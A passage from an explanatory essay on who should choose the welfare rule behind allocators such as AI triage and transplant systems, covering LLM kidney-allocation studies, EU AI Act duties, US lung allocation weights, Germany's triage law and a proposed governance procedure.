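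| Who gets the last good | Totals | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (GPT-4o's answer) | 52, 48, 20 | 120 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 47, 93, 20 | **160** | 20 |
| Person 3 | 47, 48, 43 | 138 | **43** |

Maximin would have picked the third person and the utilitarian rule the second. This is one example from one model, but it is a good reason to check a model's allocations as well as its explanations.

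### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) also compared nine models with people, using choices from earlier experiments in which people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. They almost always agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every trait, but often disagreed when traits conflicted.

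In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient who differed in age, drinking and general health. They mostly put age first, but they could still favor an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Like leximin, these rules allow no trade-offs. In other cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain, and less to time waiting.

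These choices don't show which welfare rule a model is closest to. A 30-year-old who needs a kidney has lived fewer years than a 70-year-old and has more to gain, so the utilitarian and prioritarian rules and leximin could all pick the younger patient. To tell the rules apart, a designer would need cases where the worse-off patient gains less, as Chitra does.

The models also showed much less disagreement. Across 14 choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers when the researchers asked it repeatedly. People often chose to flip a coin when given the option, but the models hardly ever did. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting those people's other decisions rose from 58% to 77%. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than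 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice. So training can bring a model's choices closer to a population's, but it doesn't reliably teach the model which cases people find hard.

*Who deserves a transplant?* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that chatbots make less nuanced decisions about kidneys than "human doctors". It was almost certainly describing the same study, which Penn State University had publicized five days earlier. The comparison with doctors is wrong. The university's announcement, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), describes the people as research participants and doesn't specify any medical training.

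Newer models seem to have produced the opposite result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. The choice was between two patients who needed a kidney, one of whom had damaged their own health, for example by smoking. In the human study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so only 9.4% of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most chose to decide at random, even though they agreed with people that the patient who had damaged their health was responsible for the harmful behavior.

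The two studies are compatible. Dickerson and colleagues' patients differed in traits such as age, which gave the models a basis for ranking them. Hosseini and colleagues made the patients identical except for past behavior, and the models usually declined to act on that difference, even when the researchers renamed the random option "flip a coin". All three welfare rules would treat these patients as tied, since they have the same prospects and neither would gain more. The people who favored the blameless patient were judging what each patient deserved, which none of the three rules counts. A designer can't use tests to settle whether an allocator should count it.

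This default also varied with the medical setting. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial but gave a hip replacement to the nonsmoker 85% of the time. Smoking made recovery from surgery harder in the hip cases, so favoring the nonsmoker may have been justified. But a company that had tested the model only on kidney cases would not have expected it.

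### Prompts, fields and formats

Engineering decisions that seem unrelated to ethics can also change the ranking. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (2025, revised January 2026), Murray, Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro real records from the American transplant system and first asked whether a kidney suited a patient. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time without instructions and 88% with a list of medical criteria, but only 75% when the researchers added worked examples to the list.

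They then gave the models 20 kidneys, each with 15 medically suitable candidates. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude picked a higher share of women than the candidate pool contained, and Gemini picked a higher share of men. Without those fields, Gemini also chose fewer Black candidates for first place, but put more of them near the top when ranking the whole list. With so few kidneys, a few candidates could account for some of these differences. Still, a designer would need to test the exact prompt, data fields and output format that the hospital will use.

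*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 208 invented cases. Each case set two values against each other, such as a patient's wishes and the fair use of scarce resources. When fair use of resources was one of the two, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. The researchers say the models mostly favored equal distribution over need. But they define "equality" by asking whether a very expensive therapy takes too large a share of the budget. A utilitarian would also turn down many such therapies, because the money could buy more health elsewhere, so this finding is not evidence for or against a utilitarian default.

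Choices differed little between models but a great deal depending on the decision maker named in the case. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. But Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the decision maker within the same case, and committees may face different dilemmas. A designer could easily check this by changing only the decision maker in each case.

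Newer models aren't necessarily closer to human judgment. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and people whether they would accept their own share of a pirate treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. The models also tended to apply stricter standards of fairness than people did. This is only indirect evidence about allocators, because judging your own share is a different task from dividing things among others, but it suggests that a company should not expect the next release to match human judgment better.

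### What a business may change

A company that builds an allocator on someone else's model can mostly choose the rule itself, according to guidelines that two large AI companies have published. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses adjust and restrict the model's default behavior within Anthropic's policies. OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so a developer's instructions override many defaults but not OpenAI's fixed rules. Under either document, a business could tell the model to rank patients by expected gain or to put the worst off first.

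Designers set some outer limits. Anthropic doesn't let a business use Claude to discriminate illegally against users. In a hospital, though, the users would normally be the staff, and the patients on the list would be third parties, whose interests Anthropic's constitution protects in more general terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and housing without human review, but a reviewer who sees only the finished list may not be able to tell which rule produced it.

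Neither company's guidelines contain a formula for combining the welfare of different people. Anthropic lists the number of people affected and their vulnerability among the things the model should weigh, but doesn't say how much each should count. If the business, which is also a designer, gives no instruction either, it and the AI company have each left the choice to the other, and the rule depends on training and the wording of the prompt.

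### One rule at every site

Consistency is one of the five tests for whoever chooses the rule, and designers should do well on it. But it also means the same people lose everywhere. Suppose five hospitals independently consider a patient whom most people would pass over. If each has a 17% chance of deciding in the patient's favor, roughly how often people in the kidney study went against the majority, the chance that at least one does is about 61%. If all five use Llama 3.3, which made the minority choice in 0.24% of its answers, the chance is about 1%.

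Supporters of a uniform rule can reply that nobody should get a kidney only because hospitals' systems happen to disagree. That is right if the shared rule is good. If it contains a mistake like the one about health costs, variety between hospitals would have protected at least some patients. Buying from several companies may not provide that variety, because the choice of model made little difference in Zhao and colleagues' cases.

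Commercial interest makes some mistakes more likely. Vendors sell allocators to hospitals and insurers, and usually not to the recipients. A buyer who wants to spend less will find a tool that predicts costs attractive, whether or not it finds the sickest patients. Vendors also have a reason to prefer rules that produce high totals, because a product that gives up some total listening to follow an operator's priorities, as in the simulations for ARMMAN, would look worse in marketing than a competitor's product that ignored those priorities.

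The economist Charles Manski has warned that people may specify a welfare function to justify a policy they already favor. In the two-group example, a designer who wants each group to get one unit can easily pick a γ that produces this split and present the result as a consequence of prioritarian ethics. If γ has to be higher, moving the zero point can restore the split. Each step looks technical, and a buyer who sees only the final formula can't tell whether the designer chose the ethics or the allocation first.

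Even a benchmark for fairness has this weakness. Most of the researchers who ran the mayor experiment work at Tencent, whose model came fourth out of 20 but only 30th on Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots. Nothing suggests that they chose the score to help it, since it would have come first among the models on output per cost alone. But the choice of formula determined which simple strategy won. If the score had used the square root of evenness, the efficient strategy would have beaten the even one by roughly 61 to 38.

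One safeguard is to publish the results of the rules the designer rejected, along with the range of γ and of zero points over which the recommended allocation stays the same. A wide range means the designer's preferences had little influence on the allocation. If the range is narrow, readers know to examine the choice of γ and zero point.

### Why a published default is still worth having

Designers have a good reply to these worries. An operator with no time to study the question will use whatever rule comes with the software, and if the designer hasn't thought about it either, that rule will usually be a plain sum. A default that the designer has tested and published is better than one that nobody has examined, even if the designer has no special right to choose it.

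Designers have to publish more than the name of a rule. The hospitals in the cost case could have read that the software ranked patients by risk and still missed the problem. They needed to know that "risk" meant future spending, and how sick the patients in each group were at the same score. For a language model, the designer should also publish the full instructions and the results on cases where the welfare rules disagree.

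The mayor experiment suggests going further and having ordinary code, rather than the language model, produce the final ranking. The model can read records and turn an operator's request into measurable goals, and the code then applies the rule, as in the Social Choice Language Model. Outsiders can inspect the rule and rerun it, and a threat in the prompt can't change it.

A default also needs a date and a version number. When an AI company replaces its model, an allocator built on it may start to rank people differently even if the operator hasn't changed its own code. Before each new version goes into use, the designer should run the same test cases on it and tell operators which recipients would move up or down.

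## If regulators choose the rule

Elected representatives give regulators their task and can take it away. Neither a clinic manager nor a software company has that kind of authority to decide how much a gain to Chitra should count against a gain to Asha. A binding rule also applies at every site, and someone who receives nothing can at least look it up. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, whereas someone who loses out under a vendor's default may have no contract with the vendor and no way to see the formula.

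These are good reasons, but regulators have used their power over allocators unevenly. The European Union has regulated the software but not the aggregation rule. American organ policy sets exact weights. Germany wrote a triage rule into law, and the US government adopted weights for income, but neither lasted three years.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats two kinds of allocator as high-risk. One is software that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care. The other is software that ranks emergency calls, dispatches first responders or triages emergency patients. A system like SAHELI would probably fall outside both groups if a European charity ran it for itself and not for a public authority, because its calls aren't emergencies.

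The Act calls the designer a "provider" and the organization that uses the system a "deployer", and its term "operator" covers both. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs, test accuracy and build the system so that people can oversee it. Before first use, a public body must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. If the output leads to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

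The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, gave providers and deployers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits and emergency triage, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

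None of these duties specifies how a designer should combine the welfare of different people. A triage system that adds up expected years of life could comply, and so could one that always puts the patient with the worst outlook first, as long as neither discriminates illegally. The Act comes closest in an annex on technical documentation, which requires providers to record "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much its parameters matter. Designers would presumably have to record whether they used a plain sum or a prioritarian rule, along with the value of γ if they used the latter. This requirement would have helped with the American hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for need, because its designers would have had to document that choice. However, the documentation is for the authorities, and patients have no general right to read it.

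### Points for donor lungs

In American organ allocation, the weights themselves are public. In December 2018, the board of OPTN, the national transplant network, approved continuous distribution as the framework for allocating all organs, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. Older policies sorted patients into classes with hard boundaries, so a patient just outside a distance limit could rank below a much healthier one just inside it. Under continuous distribution, each patient gets a single score, and small differences between patients have only small effects.

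Lung allocation switched to this system in 2023. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the weights before and after an emergency change that took effect in May 2026.

| What earns points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of surviving a year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| High chance of surviving five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder to find | 15% | 14.2% |
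| Being under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Having donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency, meaning a short trip for the lungs | 10% | 15% |

This score ranks patients for one pair of lungs, so it isn't an aggregation rule in the strict sense. It combines several principles that operators use separately. The first row favors the patients in greatest need, the second favors those who will be best off afterward, and the fifth rewards people for a past donation. A utilitarian, a prioritarian and a defender of leximin could each support part of the score, but none of them would have chosen this combination.

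According to Valapour, OPTN set the original weights for biology and patient access through several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from the choices people make. The lung committee then asked for further modeling to help set the weights for urgency, survival after the transplant and efficiency. Slides in the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) show that efficiency got 10% because that weight produced the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions. Lowering the weight also reduced deaths, but by less once it was below 10%.

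*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that in early results transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, though some disparities remained. But in October 2025, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the new system to a rise in lungs going to patients out of sequence. OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes that would make the list easier to follow.

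The committee had only weeks to work on this. Its models showed more deaths on the waiting list once the efficiency weight went above 15%. At 15%, with a new distance formula, lungs traveled much less and most of the harm to children and people with blood type O disappeared, but short patients remained vulnerable. According to OPTN's minutes, all committee members were uncomfortable with any change, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling toward its earlier level. They still voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that the 15% version was the most responsible one if the board had to act. The board adopted it 30 to 2 on November 20, 2025.

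Raising the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 points out of 100 makes it count about 59% more relative to the other criteria, because the ratio of its weight to theirs rises from 10/90 to 15/85. Suppose that under the old weights one patient leads by 6 points on the other criteria combined, while a second leads by half the efficiency scale. That efficiency lead is worth 5 points, so the first patient gets the lungs. Under the new weights, the first patient's lead shrinks to 5.7 points and the second's grows to 7.5, so the second patient gets them.

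The change drew heavy criticism. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objected that the board had skipped the usual public comment before the decision and had overridden unanimous opposition from its own medical experts. The minutes support the first complaint, but the second is less clear-cut because the same experts had also chosen the version that the board adopted. Directors of lung programs in California and Washington told HRSA that the change would worsen geographic disparities. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, first stressed the harm to fairness but has partly changed his mind. He now thinks that giving distance more weight could give hospitals less reason to keep patients waiting until they are extremely ill, though he thinks deaths on the waiting list may rise at first.

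The policy is still temporary. Public comment ran until July 3, 2026, and the amendment expires 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts a permanent version. In its August update, HRSA (2026) reported other board decisions but no final vote on lungs. Work on other organs has also stalled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency told OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation.

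Even so, an outsider can see which points changed, how many people voted for the change and what the models predicted. Hardly any hospital or software company publishes that much about its own rule. It is harder to tell who made the decision, because the board voted but OPTN (2026) describes its action as a response to an HRSA directive. A patient who objects therefore has to persuade both the board and HRSA.

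### A region that loses by sharing

Sharing organs over a larger area wastes fewer of them, because a kidney that suits nobody nearby may suit someone farther away. However, Okada (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* to show that, under a utilitarian rule, a region can end up worse off than if it had kept its organs.

In the model, patients join the list at random and leave it if they wait too long. Organs also arrive at random, and each is wasted unless it goes to a compatible patient at once. In an example with two regions, region 1 gets five times as many organs as region 2 and has a third as many new patients. A transplant is worth 2 to some patients and 1 to others. Half of region 1's new patients would gain 2, compared with five out of six in region 2. The utilitarian rule gives each organ to the compatible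 patient who gains most, wherever that patient lives.

The table shows the chance of a transplant and the average benefit per new patient, calculated from Okada's formulas. In the utilitarian column, region 1 comes first when patients from the two regions would gain equally, which is the best case for region 1 under that rule.

| | Separate lists | Utilitarian rule | Okada's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
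| Region 1, larger gain | 40% | 45% | 45% |
| Region 1, smaller gain | 26% | 2% | 17% |
| Region 2, larger gain | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| Region 2, smaller gain | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average benefit in region 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Average benefit in region 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Region 1's average falls by about 14% because its patients who would gain less from a transplant now wait behind many patients from region 2. This gives region 1 a reason to leave if it can, and if it left, region 2's patients would again have almost no chance of a transplant.

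Okada's remedy is to maximize the total benefit on the condition that no region does worse than it would alone. This is always possible in the model because sharing saves organs that would otherwise go to waste, and the planner can use those organs to compensate the region that gives up organs. The method produces one priority list. In the example, every gain in region 1 counts twice, so a patient there with a gain of 1 ties with a patient in region 2 with a gain of 2. A lottery at registration breaks the tie by placing about 46% of region 1's lower-gain patients above region 2's higher-gain patients and the rest below. The total benefit is about 6% lower than under the plain utilitarian rule but about 50% higher than with separate lists.

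Okada also fitted the model roughly to American kidney data from 2023, with 11 regions and the same gain for every patient. A single national list produced 2.6% more transplants than separate lists, but four regions did worse, and in one of them a patient's chance of a transplant fell by 34 percentage points. The remedy produced the same number of transplants and left no region worse off.

A prioritarian may object that the remedy gives double weight to the region that is already better off. It protects what region 1 would have on its own, whether or not region 1 has a moral claim to all the organs donated there. That may be worth accepting when the members are countries, as in Eurotransplant, which runs a shared list for several countries. Within one country, a regulator can usually require every region to take part, so it needs the remedy only if it thinks regions deserve this protection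 or if they have the political power to block the policy. Okada mentions complaints in the United States about organs leaving the Midwest.

A guarantee for regions also doesn't protect everyone within them. Under the remedy, region 1's average stays the same, but the chances of its patients with smaller gains fall from 26% to 17%. Okada shows that a stricter version can protect all four groups, but it gives up a further 4.4% of the total benefit. All these figures depend on a simplified model, in which every patient is equally likely to be compatible with an organ and equally likely to leave the list. Neither assumption holds for real patients, whose blood types and illnesses differ, and Okada doesn't know how to extend the algorithm to cover these differences. The basic reason for sharing still holds, because a joint list can always reproduce the separate lists' allocations and also use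 the organs they waste.

### Germany's triage law

In December 2022, Germany's parliament passed a federal law on how to allocate intensive care during shortages at least partly due to an infectious disease. As the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Once a patient had a bed or a ventilator, nobody could take it away for someone else.

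If patients die without the bed, this criterion saves the most people, at least among those still waiting. It is a utilitarian rule with an unusual measure of welfare, since it counts every survivor equally, however long they live. Suppose a 75-year-old with a 70% chance of survival and a 30-year-old with a 60% chance need the last bed. The law gives it to the older patient. A rule that maximized expected years of life would choose the younger one, and so would a prioritarian who looks at whole lifetimes.

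Parliament had reason to leave out future years of life, because a rule that counts them can work against anyone whose disability shortens life. In 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court had ruled, in a case brought by people with severe disabilities, that the legislature had to protect them from discrimination when intensive care runs short. The ban on removing a patient from a ventilator applies regardless of the chances of survival, so a patient with a 10% chance keeps the ventilator even if a newcomer with a 90% chance will die without it.

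Fourteen doctors then challenged the provision in court with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat (German Disability Council). In an order published on November 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court declared the provision void. The court found that it interfered with doctors' freedom to practice their occupation, which includes choosing a treatment. Only a valid law can justify such interference, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. The court saw the provision as managing the consequences of a pandemic, which is the responsibility of Germany's 16 states, rather than fighting the disease. Two of the eight justices dissented.

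The court rejected the doctors' separate claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. It never decided whether short-term survival is a fair criterion, so a state could pass much the same rule, and the 2021 ruling still requires lawmakers to protect disabled patients. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once. The council warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that people with disabilities fear their protection will depend on where they live.

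Patients won a duty of protection in court in 2021, and doctors later had the law meant to fulfill it struck down. A public mandate for an allocator therefore has to come from a body with the authority to issue it. A hospital that had built the federal criterion into its triage software would have relied on a law that was never in force, because the ruling is retroactive.

### Income weights in Washington and London

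The American example involves guidance for officials rather than a law. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of a regulation. Traditional analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gets it. The version of November 2023 let agencies weight dollars by income, with a formula that gives a person at the median income a weight of 1:

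weight = (median income / person's income)^1.4

The UK Treasury's Green Book, a guide to judging public spending, uses the same formula in its 2022 edition, with an exponent of 1.3.

| Person's income | Weight under Circular A-4 (2023) | Weight under the Green Book (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| The median | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Suppose an agency can choose between a rule worth $1,000 to a person with the median income and one worth $600 to a person with half that income. Without weights, the first rule is worth more. The second is worth $1,584 with the American weights and $1,477 with the British ones, so it ranks higher under both.

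Using these weights, like taking the logarithm of income, doesn't in itself give priority to the worse off. Both guides base the weights on an extra dollar being worth less to a rich person, and a prioritarian would add further weight for people whose welfare is low. So a regulator that wants a prioritarian allocator can't simply use 1.4 as γ, especially if the allocator already measures welfare in weeks of listening or years of life.

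The American version had little time to take effect. It applied to most proposed regulations from March 2024 and to other final regulations from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses. The reversal didn't follow any finding that an extra dollar matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. In Britain, by contrast, the 2003, 2018 and 2022 editions all included income weights, under governments of both main parties. Political reversal is therefore a serious risk for a regulator's rule, but it isn't inevitable.

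### Exceptions, reversals, lobbying and repairs

A national rule can be too coarse for some of the people it covers. In the lung models, short patients were especially sensitive to the new weights, and regulators writing a rule for the average hospital may overlook problems that ARMMAN's staff would spot in a week. Regulators can address this by allowing exceptions. Lung programs can apply to a national review board for extra points for a patient whose score does not reflect the case, and the May 2026 change kept those exceptions in proportion. This works better than letting each hospital depart from the list, because one body sees all the requests and can notice when many of them have the same cause, which would suggest that the formula needs fixing.

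The objection that regulators may reverse the rule is harder to answer, because the power to reverse a rule is part of what makes it legitimate. If voters elect a government that rejects income weights, its officials should be able to withdraw them. The objection applies to changes that nobody has to justify. A legislature can require the regulator to publish which recipients would move up or down before a new rule takes effect, and to give reasons that address the evidence for the old rule. Operators and designers can also reverse their rules, usually with less notice.

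Organized interests may also capture the regulator. Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, argue that regulators hear more from well-funded groups than from marginalized people, who have less time and money to make their case. They add that the public often can't find out why a regulator made a decision. Lung policy is an unusual example because the well-organized doctors and patient groups lost. But the people who moved up the list because they live near a donor hospital don't know that they did, so they could hardly have organized to ask for the change or to defend it.

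As a remedy, Hofweber and colleagues propose a system in which separate AI agents represent the preferences of each group with a stake in a regulation. A published method would then combine these preferences into a recommendation, and a regulator who rejected it might have to explain why. In their example, a town must decide where to put several polluting power plants. A majority vote puts them all in one neighborhood, because everyone else prefers that. A method that gives people more influence the more they stand to lose may spread the plants out. Nobody has built such a system for regulation, and someone would still have to choose how to combine the preferences, just as someone has to choose an allocator's aggregation rule. Publishing the method and the reasons would help even without the AI agents. HRSA has taken more ordinary precautions by separating OPTN's board from the contractor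 that runs the transplant network and by drafting new conflict-of-interest forms for board and committee members.

The last risk is that a mistake affects everyone and persists. Hofweber and colleagues note that changing a final regulation can mean weighing all the evidence again. According to Sinha, patients with blood type O still wait longer for lungs than other patients, even though OPTN made a correction in September 2023. For the emergency change, the board gave up public comment before the vote to act faster, but the new weights still took more than five months to come into force.

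Regulators can reduce this risk by planning for repairs when they adopt a rule. The lung amendment has an expiry date, so the board must review the results or lose the policy. A regulator could also try new weights in a few regions first, which would limit the harm from a mistake and provide a comparison group. Because of its size, a national system can also detect harms that a single clinic would miss. If a formula slightly raises the death rate among short patients, a hospital that transplants a handful of them each year will attribute the extra deaths to chance. A regulator with every hospital's records can see the pattern if someone is assigned to look for it.

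## How to divide the choice and hear the people affected

Nobody has to choose the whole rule alone. A regulator has the mandate to set limits, a designer can test settings before anyone depends on them, and an operator knows the program. The following procedure uses all three and gives recipients a role too:

1. The regulator excludes some rules and sets a range for γ.
2. The designer offers a few tested settings within that range, shows who gains and loses under each, and sets a default.
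3. The operator picks a setting before seeing any named cases and records a reason.
4. Recipients can see the rule and appeal.
5. An auditor checks that the allocations follow the rule.

Parts of this process already exist. OPTN publishes its weights, for example, and NICE hears appeals. But each step has problems, some of which become clear only when you work through the numbers.

### What the regulator rules out

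The regulator can start by ruling out settings that hardly anyone would defend, such as any rule that can level down, maximin without a tie-breaker, and the Atkinson formula applied to data without a true zero. Setting the range for γ is harder, because the same range can fully determine the outcome in one case but have no effect in another.

In the two-group example, the allocation changes at γ ≈ 0.42 and again at γ ≈ 1.82.

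| Range the regulator permits | Allocations the operator can still reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | (3, 8) |
| 0 to 1 | (1, 12) and (3, 8) |
| 1 to 2 | (3, 8) and (5, 4) |
| 0 to 2 | All three |

If the regulator permits any γ from 0.5 to 1.5, the operator's choice doesn't affect the allocation, because every value in that range gives each group one unit. A range of 0 to 2 leaves the allocation entirely to the operator. Even a ban on maximin would have no effect, because the operator could get the same allocation with γ = 2.

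Even a range that looks as narrow as 0.5 to 1.5 can affect which of the three mothers gets the call. If the rule weights their predicted chances of engaging, the call switches from Asha to Chitra at a γ of about 1.5, the upper end of the range. A regulator should therefore test a proposed range on many real cases and count how often the allocation changes within it, to see how much power the operator really has.

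The range also means little unless the scores have a fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every score in the two-group example moves the first switch to about 1.36. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 then permits (1, 12) as well as (3, 8), even though the regulation is the same.

A range needs less agreement than a single number, though its ends may seem arbitrary. Someone who favors 0.7 and someone who favors 1.3 can both accept 0.5 to 1.5, and test cases can help set the ends. Many allocators have no regulator to set the range. For a program like SAHELI, the charity's board or its main funder could do so instead. Neither has a public mandate, and a funder may prefer whatever produces high totals, so either should publish its reasons and let outsiders comment first.

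### A short list from the designer

Few operators will know what to do with a free choice between 0.5 and 1.5. They need a short list of policies and the results of each. The portfolios that Kim and colleagues developed are one way to make the list. They score a policy by a generalized mean of the groups' results:

((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p), with p = 1 − γ

This ranks policies in the same order as the Atkinson formula, but the score is in units of welfare, so it makes sense to ask whether a policy reaches 90% of the best possible score.

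Suppose the target is 90% of the best score. The software starts with a γ high enough (about 25 with 12 groups) that the best policy for it also meets the target at every higher value, including maximin. It then lowers γ until it can no longer guarantee that this policy meets the target. It adds the best policy for that γ to the list and repeats the process with the new policy until it reaches γ = 0.

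The software doesn't need to check every value of γ between 2 and 3, because lowering γ never lowers a policy's score or the best possible score. If a policy's score at γ = 3 is at least 90% of the best score at γ = 2, the policy meets the target throughout that range.

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the list's length that doesn't depend on the number of groups. If the largest possible reward is ten times the smallest, the limit is about 45 policies for a 90% target, but none of their tests needed more than ten.

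For ARMMAN's program, the 200 candidate policies came from the Social Choice Language Model. Two candidates picked at random reached 55% of the best score at the γ where they did worst, while the two that the method chose reached 98%. But when the researchers picked values of γ at random and took the best policy for each, two policies reached 94%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from offering policies that are best for some γ, and spacing the γ values carefully adds a little more.

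The guarantee also assumes that the software finds the best policy each time. In a simulation of a taxi serving four routes, a list of eight policies with a 90% target reached only 87%, probably because the training was partly random. Designers should measure what a list achieves instead of relying on the proof.

A list can have a good guarantee and still leave out the option that many people want. Suppose the designer may offer only two of the three allocations in the two-group example and wants to cover every γ from 0 to maximin. The best pair turns out to be the two extremes:

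| Pair on the list | Share of the best score at the worst γ |
|---|---|
| (1, 12) and (5, 4) | 88% |
| (3, 8) and (5, 4) | 85% |
| (1, 12) and (3, 8) | 75% |

The pair with the best guarantee omits the even split, which is the right answer for every γ between 0.42 and 1.82. The regulator's range helps, because if the list has to cover only 0.5 to 1.5, (3, 8) alone reaches 100%. The percentages also compare a policy only with the other candidates, so a score of 98% would not have revealed it if none of the 200 candidates had helped women who share a phone.

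For each setting, the designer should therefore show the results for every group and how many people would lose a place they would have had under the default.

The default may be the weakest part of this step, because if most operators keep it, the designer has in effect chosen for them. The software could ask the operator to look at the alternatives before it accepts any setting, including the default. That won't make a busy manager think hard, but it would be harder to claim later that nobody knew there was a choice.

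### A choice before the names

Picking a setting before seeing the list resembles a choice in Rawls's original position, but the operator still knows its budget, its funder's targets and the kind of people it usually serves, and can choose with those in mind.

The main argument against this step is that people learn from real cases, as ARMMAN's staff did. So the operator can still change the setting, but only from the next intake and with a new reason. If the software has a plain error, such as reading an income field backwards, staff should fix it at once and log the fix separately.

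A clinic gives a useful reason when it names a fact about its program and explains why that fact favors its setting over the next one on the list. For example, it might write, "Mothers with the highest risk score have three times as many complications here, so we give them more weight." Others can check that claim, and a clinic with the same figures can ask itself why it chose differently. "We want to be fair" is not a useful reason because it would fit any setting. If two clinics with similar patients choose differently and neither can name a relevant difference, the regulator has a good case for narrowing the range.

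### Appeals and audits

Publishing the rule lets recipients check how it was applied to them, but it may also tempt people to understate their income or exaggerate their symptoms. That risk is a reason to verify the few fields that affect the ranking most. It isn't a strong reason to keep the rule secret, because well-connected people tend to learn it anyway.

People may appeal against either their record or the rule. A mother may say that her record is wrong, perhaps because it lists her husband's phone, and staff can fix that within days. If she objects to the rule instead, her complaint should go to whoever set the part she objects to, so the public description of the allocator has to name who is responsible for each part. Otherwise the parties who share the choice can easily blame one another, as patients who object to NICE's severity weights may already find.

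With a fixed budget, a successful appeal takes a place from another person. The operator could reserve some places for successful appeals, say 20 of 1,000 weekly calls, and give any unused places to the next mothers on the list. A transplant network can't keep kidneys in reserve, so it can only correct the patient's position for the next offer.

Appeals also come late, so a mother who wins hers in week six has already missed the advice for week five. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, criticize ways of governing technology that give marginalized communities little power until after they have been harmed. The people affected therefore need a say before the allocator goes into use, as well as a right to appeal.

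The operator stores each week's data and the version of the software used. The auditor's main task is to rerun that software on the data and compare the result with what happened. If the software listed 1,000 mothers and health workers called 940 of them and 60 others, the auditor asks about the 60. A small charity could afford this for a few randomly chosen weeks a year.

This check would catch kidneys given out of list order, but not a bad rule that everybody follows. The American hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for need would have passed. So the auditor should also report how each group fared and whether the benefits the designer predicted appeared. The auditor shouldn't depend on the designer or the operator for its next contract.

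### A food allocator that its users built

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a more ambitious way of giving people a say, which was to let them build the rule. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers on its staff had been matching donations to recipients by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day each, and 20% of the organizations were getting 70% of the donations.

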